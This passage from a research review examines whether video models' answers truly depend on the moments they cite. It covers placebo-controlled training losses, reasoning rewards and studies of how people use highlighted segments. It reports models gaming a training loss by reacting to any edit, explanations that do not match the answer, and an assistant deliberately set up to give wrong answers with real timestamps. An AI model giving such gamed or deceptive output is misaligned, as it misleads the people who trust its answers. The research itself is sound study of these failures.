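placebo bound: max(0, d_O − 1.25 · d_O(base) − 0.10)

The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive and approaches zero as z becomes more negative. β is a scaling factor, usually 0.1, and d_O is the placebo drop from the audit.

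The evidence margin shrinks as editing the event lowers the answer's probability more than it did in the base model. If training used only this term, the model could easily reduce it by losing confidence whenever any part of the video looks damaged.

The placebo contrast removes that solution by comparing the two edits. If training has made both more damaging by the same amount, the bracket is zero and the term stays at ln 2 (about 0.69), however large that amount is. If the bracket reaches 30, the term falls to 0.05. An answer has about 18 tokens, so a bracket of 30 means a difference of about 1.7 per token.

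The contrast depends only on the difference between the evidence drop and the placebo drop, so both could grow as long as the evidence drop grew faster. The placebo bound prevents this by penalising the placebo drop once it passes a limit set slightly above the base model's placebo drop. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose placebo drop is −0.06, the limit is 0.025.

Jin and colleagues add these terms to ordinary supervised training, which has its own weight, α. They trained on 2,400 examples with five kinds of edit, including blacking frames out, pixelating them and replacing them with frames from another video. Leaving terms out shows what each one does. In these runs, α was 0.5 wherever the loss included the evidence margin:

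| Loss | Evidence drop | Placebo drop | Γ | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.09 | +9.4 |
| Plus evidence margin | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.54 | +6.7 |
| Plus placebo contrast | 2.80 | 0.49 | +2.05 | −3.8 |
| Plus placebo bound | 1.82 | 0.01 | +1.63 | +4.4 |

When trained with only the evidence margin, the model mostly learned to react to any edit. Blacking out unrelated frames did two thirds as much damage as blacking out the event. A deletion test without a placebo would have ranked this model above the one trained with the full loss, because its evidence drop is larger. The drop in accuracy in the third row may not be a general effect of leaving out the bound, since another version without it, which weighted the edits equally, gained 3.8 points.

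### What the model learned

The full loss made the model sensitive to damage at the times named in the answer, and it also made that sensitivity depend on the question. Jin and colleagues kept the answer fixed but changed the question to another event. Masking the new event then mattered more than masking the original one in ten of the eleven models they had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1 and tested this way. In models trained from VideoChat-R1, changing the question cut the dependence on the original event by half to two thirds but didn't reverse it, so these models had partly learned to depend on the times named in the answer whatever the question was.

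The dependence also appeared when the models wrote their own answers. On the first 1,000 test questions, the model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a correct interval for 52.3 per cent. Masking the event reduced this to 8.7 per cent, and masking other frames raised it to 55.8 per cent. The base model's figures were 48.9, 17.0 and 54.3 per cent.

Many of the lost answers became refusals. Most of this model's Γ comes from the tokens that begin and frame the answer, which determine whether it gives an interval or declines, and very little comes from the timestamps. The model has therefore learned mainly to decline when the event is missing. Refusals don't explain the whole effect, because Γ was about 1.0 among the questions it still answered with the event masked. When Jin and colleagues applied the evidence margin and placebo contrast only to the timestamp tokens, the timestamps became strongly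 dependent on the event, and accuracy rose by a similar amount.

### What it costs

The weight α controls a tradeoff between accuracy and Γ. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising α from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points but lowered Γ from 2.03 to 1.03. More data reduced the tradeoff. With 4,800 examples and α at 0.5, Γ reached 2.78 and accuracy rose by 8.1 points.

Evidence dependence rose in every base model that Jin and colleagues trained, but the effect on accuracy varied:

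| Base model | Γ | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.63 | +4.4 |
| TimeZero | +1.40 | +0.5 |
| Time-R1 | +1.46 | +0.9 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +1.43 | −2.7 |
| TimeLens-8B | +1.36 | +20.9 |

The large gain for TimeLens-8B mostly reflects the original labellers' habits. On the 870 questions with two sets of labels, the same training lowered its accuracy under the TimeLens labels from 62.4 to 42.9 per cent. On QVHighlights, a dataset not used in training, the objective did not raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 6.8 points. The objective also lowered TimeZero's accuracy there by almost 4 points.

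These drawbacks largely disappear when the new terms are added to reinforcement learning with a small weight. Rewarding Qwen2.5-VL-7B for overlap raised its accuracy by about 16 points and left Γ near zero. With the placebo-controlled loss added at a weight of 0.01, accuracy still rose by 15 to 16 points and Γ reached about 0.9. On QVHighlights, the combination gained 11.2 points, compared with 12.2 for the overlap reward alone. This is probably the most practical version, since it loses some of the dependence on the interval but almost no accuracy.

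### What reliance makes possible

If an answer depends on the claimed interval, correcting the interval should correct the answer. The replacement test that barely helped Video-Thinker and Video-o3 did more for the models that Shu and colleagues had trained on EviCe:

| Model | Gain in accuracy, one pass | Gain in accuracy, with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing (Video-Thinker and Video-o3) | +1.6 points | +3.4 points |
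| Reinforcement learning only | +5.6 points | +10.7 points |
| Fine-tuning on EviCe, then reward for overlap | +22.6 points | +21.4 points |

This would be useful to a coach or an instructor, who could point a model to the right moment and expect it to base its judgement on that moment. But the models trained on EviCe also rely more on the intervals they get wrong, so if one marks the wrong jump, the mistake is more likely to affect its answer.

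Practice at finding events improved a model's answers only when the answers already relied on the intervals it found. Shu and colleagues added up to 10,000 grounding examples to reinforcement learning and rewarded only the overlap between the model's interval and the correct one. For the model already fine-tuned on EviCe, accuracy on Video-Oasis rose from 34.7 to 36.8 per cent. Without that fine-tuning, accuracy didn't improve and ReGAP fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

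### Rewarding reasoning that depends on the video

Reliance on video can also be a target for a model's written reasoning. TaRO, a method from Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, adds a reward for this to reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and then an interval. TaRO shuffles the frames around the annotated start and end of the event and calculates

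d = average log-probability of the reasoning for the intact video − the same for the shuffled video

An output earns a bonus if its d is above its group's average and its interval overlaps enough with the annotated one. The idea is that scrambling the moments at the event's boundaries should make reasoning that describes them less probable.

TaRO has no placebo edit. Every output in a group is tested on the same shuffled video, so a general sensitivity to damage partly cancels out in the comparison with the group's average. But an output could still get the bonus because its wording is sensitive to any edit of the video. Shuffling the whole video or cropping it at random gave slightly lower accuracy than shuffling at the boundaries, which suggests that the location matters, but neither is a matched control for how much the reasoning depends on the event.

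The bonus alone raised accuracy on Charades-STA from 61.1 to 63.1 per cent. The full method, which also starts training with reasoning assembled from timestamped captions, reached 64.8 per cent. When the researchers turned the reasoning off after training, accuracy stayed at 64.8 per cent on Charades-STA and fell by only 0.9 and 1.5 points on two other datasets. They suggest that the model has absorbed the skill and no longer needs to write out its reasoning for simple questions. They may be right, but the result also means that the reasoning can depend on the video while the interval hardly depends on the reasoning. In one of their examples, the reasoning identifies the right times, but the final interval contradicts them.

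### Performance on unfamiliar data

A model that uses the right evidence might cope better with new kinds of video. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report a correlation of 0.83 that seems to support this. They had eight models, including GPT-4o, write out their reasoning on three benchmarks covering video questions, indoor navigation and household tasks. Software that detects objects and actions then checked each claim against the video. If it confirmed two of the three claims in a step, the step scored 0.67.

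Models with higher average scores for their reasoning steps lost less performance on unfamiliar objects, buildings and tasks. On video questions, GPT-4o averaged 71.8 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 77.3 to 71.4 per cent on unfamiliar data. CLIP-ViL, a much smaller model, averaged 48.2 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 62.3 to 48.7 per cent.

Rahman and colleagues call this relationship a "behavioral law", which is too strong for 24 data points from eight models. They report that it holds after they adjust statistically for ordinary accuracy. But the reasoning scores rank the eight models in the same order as ordinary accuracy does on all three benchmarks, so it is hard to separate well-supported reasoning from general ability. The reasoning scores also measure whether a description matches the video, and a model can describe a video correctly but base its answer on something else.

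Experiments that change dependence directly are less encouraging. Jin and colleagues tested their models on questions where events occur at different times from those in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning kept 36 per cent of its accuracy gain on familiar questions. Two runs of the placebo-controlled objective kept 35 and 45 per cent, although the resulting models depended much more on the evidence. With twice as many training examples, the objective kept 71 per cent and fine-tuning 46 per cent, but fine-tuning still had the larger gain on the unfamiliar questions (9.2 points, compared with 7.4).

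### Larger models and scored performances

Shu and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Jin and colleagues trained models of about the same size. Jin and colleagues also audited Qwen2.5-VL-32B without training it. Its confidence depended on the event about as much as the 7-billion-parameter version's did, so more parameters alone made little difference in that family. Neither study shows how the largest models would respond to the same training. ReGAP and the fixed-answer audit both need the probabilities a model assigns to its output, which the developers of closed models may not provide. Counting how often the answer changes after a deletion needs only the answers, so outsiders could run this test on any model that accepts edited video.

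All of these training results concern questions with a correct option or events with a labelled time, so the methods would need some changes to work with scores. Certification relies on judges getting an answer right or wrong, but a predicted skating score is always off by some amount. The placebo-controlled loss may be easier to adapt. Training could reward a model whose score rises more when a clean landing replaces a faulty one than when it replaces another clean one.

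## Do highlighted segments help people judge a score?

Highlighted segments can make people feel that they understand a score better, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell a good score from a bad one. Matsuyama and colleagues interviewed ten figure skaters in Japan, with 2 to 13 years of experience, about IRIS, which grades each element from its own segment and adds up the points. After watching each of two programmes, the skaters saw four increasingly detailed displays. At every stage, they rated whether they agreed with the score and whether they understood how the AI had predicted it, using a seven-point scale on which negative numbers meant that they did not.

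| Display | Average self-rated understanding |
|---|---|
| Score only | −0.85 |
| Plus the planned elements | −0.70 |
| Plus the segments | −0.05 |
| Plus the points for each element and component | 1.05 |

Agreement with the score averaged 1.05 and did not differ between displays. The explanations could still have helped, because a useful explanation should increase agreement with good scores and reduce agreement with bad ones, and those effects could cancel out in an average. The study didn't test whether the skaters could distinguish good scores from bad ones.

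Understanding rose most when the points appeared. One skater was impressed that IRIS had found the jumps, spins and steps, but said it was "not clear at what step and for what reason the score is given". Once the points were on the screen, the skaters could dispute particular grades. One thought IRIS had taken too much off for a triple loop, and another wanted more points for a combination of two triple toe loops.

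The segments also led one skater to overestimate IRIS. She was amazed that it recognised the steps and concluded that it must be able to judge footwork too. But IRIS uses one network to find the steps and another to grade them, so finding the steps correctly is weak evidence that it can grade them well.

Ten skaters is a small sample, and they all saw the displays in the same order. Matsuyama and colleagues chose this order because each display contained everything in the one before. But by the fourth display, the skaters had already discussed the same performance three times, which may have raised their ratings. The skaters also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it by asking, for example, how the score would change if the performer had landed a failed jump.

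### Right and wrong highlights

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, measured how well people performed a task. They recruited 160 people online to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. There were four groups of 40:

- One group had only the videos.
- Another also saw an AI system's answer to each question.
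- A third saw the answer and the system's explanation, which highlighted segments under the progress bar and listed the actions, objects and places detected in them.
- The last group saw the same answers, but with explanations that the system had produced for other questions.

The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly, and participants saw the right answer after each question.

People who saw the system's real explanations made fewer errors and worked faster than people who saw only its answers. People who saw only the answers did not do significantly better than people without AI. People who saw mismatched explanations also worked faster than those who saw only the answers, but they made more errors and did worse even than people without AI. They agreed with the system least often, although it was usually right. Nourani and colleagues conclude that bad explanations made people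 rely on the system too little.

The mismatched explanations were both unfaithful and implausible. The researchers checked in advance that the highlighted segments did not happen to show anything helpful. For example, someone who clicked on a segment to see an orange being cut might find a person at the sink. A post-rationalised interval would show the orange being cut, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people can detect such intervals.

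Highlighted segments often can't help people judge a score from a single video. Models A and B, for example, had identical displays. A coach might learn to tell the two apart over many routines, if B's scores hardly changed when skaters stopped stumbling. In the cooking experiment, however, practice with explanations didn't measurably improve people's sense of how the system behaved. After the 20 questions, the groups that had seen explanations predicted the system's answers to 20 new ones no better than the group that had seen only answers.

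### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions to the extent that it helps them check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because the maze may have another route that works.

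Even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person classifies 80 per cent of images correctly and an AI only 10 per cent, but the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest alone, so the expected accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld call performance complementary when people and AI together do better than either does alone. They reviewed published experiments on 29 decision tasks and judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five. Performance was complementary in all five. It was also complementary in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already public, so the results could have influenced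 their decisions.

One of the 24 is an experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. They had students use a similar system to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules in 30 cooking videos. One rule was that staff cut carrots only on rectangular boards. About half of the 110 students in the analysis saw highlighted segments and the other explanations. The researchers also varied whether students first checked rules that exposed the system's strengths or its weaknesses.

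The explanations had no significant effect on errors. Students who saw the system's strengths first made more errors, with or without explanations, probably because they had learned to trust it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it detected the things it was good at. When the students later predicted whether the system would match a picture to a query, they were right about 60 per cent of the time whether or not they had seen explanations. Those who had seen explanations were more confident, and they rated the segments as the most helpful part.

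Fok and Weld's argument may explain why highlights reduced errors in the first cooking experiment but not in the second. A viewer can confirm from one segment that someone cut an orange, but can't confirm from a segment with a carrot on a rectangular board that nobody used a round one in any of the 30 videos. The two experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

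### Checking the event and checking the score

A coach can quickly replay a ten-second segment and confirm that the skater stumbled, but whether 7.0 is a fair score also depends on the other 50 seconds. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with a film review that an AI wrongly labels as positive. The AI highlights praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader can quickly confirm that the praise is there without getting any closer to the right answer.

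More complete explanations can help. In another version of the maze, the task is to find the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit would be little use, while the shortest routes to all three would let people compare them. IRIS's full display is closer to showing all three routes, because it gives the points for every element, and the skaters did use it to argue about individual grades. But a grade is harder to check than a route through a maze. Even the judges differed by up to three marks on Viktoria Helgesson's opening jump, so a coach who disagrees with IRIS by one mark may not have found an error.

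Replaying the segment also doesn't show that the model used it. Fok and Weld think that when someone has a single decision to make, being able to check the answer matters more than faithfulness. This seems right if the decision is whether the skater stumbled, since models A and B are equally useful for that. It is wrong for a coach who wants to know what would raise the model's next score, since only A's explanation helps with that. They limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model.

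### When people skip the segment

A segment lets people check a score quickly only if they watch it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about short news and history videos, such as what the thieves dropped in the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave wrong answers in the third. The researchers counted a segment as watched if a participant had seen more than half of the part that contained the answer.

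Without AI, people who had not watched the relevant segment were 30 to 37 percentage points less accurate than those who had. The helpful assistant reduced this gap to 5 to 8 points. On the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes, people who had watched the segment were also more accurate with the assistant (93.3 per cent) than without AI (86.2 per cent).

The wrong answers did most damage when people had skipped the segment. These are the differences in accuracy from people without AI:

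| | Videos under a minute | Longer videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the segment | −9.4 points | −5.1 points |
| Did not watch it | −29.1 points | −32.5 points |

In the round with wrong answers, people skipped the relevant segment for 45 per cent of questions about short videos and 60 per cent of questions about longer ones. Only about 20 per cent of the answers they gave without watching were correct. Yet average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, and was only slightly lower when people had not watched the segment.

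Participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general, so the table probably overstates how much watching would protect someone who normally doesn't watch. People also relied on the assistant more as they got used to it. With the helpful assistant and longer videos, the share of answers that came from the AI alone rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 59 per cent in the third.

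Møller and colleagues instructed the deceptive assistant to refer to real timestamps and real details in the videos. A real timestamp therefore does little to protect someone who doesn't check that moment in the video. They did not compare answers with and without timestamps, so we don't know whether the timestamps made the wrong answers more convincing.

Watching a segment would probably protect people less from a wrong score than from a wrong answer to a question. The segment about the robbery contains the whole answer, while a stumble is only part of what a score depends on.

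### Feedback for surgical trainees

A highlight may help surgical trainees even if it doesn't help them judge their score, because it can show them what to practise. The most encouraging result comes from a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues. The review *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Training in Laparoscopic Suturing* reports that the study's AI-based video feedback substantially improved needle handling, especially among weaker trainees. A later review, *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, reports that needle-driving scores improved too. These results concern the feedback as a whole, so they don't show how much a highlighted segment contributes. Any benefit may also be uneven, since SAIS's highlights were less reliable for some groups of surgeons.

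*An Integrated Video-AI Platform for Action-Level Microanastomosis Training and Performance Feedback* (2026) presents a system for practising how to join tiny blood vessels under a microscope. Seventeen people took part in the user study, but only three answered the follow-up survey. They rated the structured video feedback 4.00 out of 5, and average confidence in completing the procedure was 3.00, compared with 2.00 in the group before training. With three respondents, a one-point change in one person's rating moves the average by a third of a point, so these results are hardly evidence of a benefit.

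*Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) compared short clips with a full demonstration in a randomised study of twelve medical students, who practised stitching a wound on a training board. An AI system measured the angle of their hands and the gap between thumb and index finger during each step, such as passing the needle or tying the knot. It picked the three measurements that differed most from the average of five experts.

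One group watched clips of an expert performing just those steps, each with a sentence about how the student's hand differed. The other group watched an expert place a whole stitch. All the students also watched a recording of their own work. On average, the performance of students who saw the clips moved closer to the experts' and that of the others moved further away, but the results varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Both groups rated their understanding of the feedback at 3.58 out of 5, and they rated its usefulness similarly.

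The study had too few students to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and a hand position closer to an expert's doesn't necessarily mean a better stitch. The students' confidence in their suturing rose from 3.58 to 4.92 out of 10, but there was no significant difference between the groups, so the increase isn't evidence that the clips helped.
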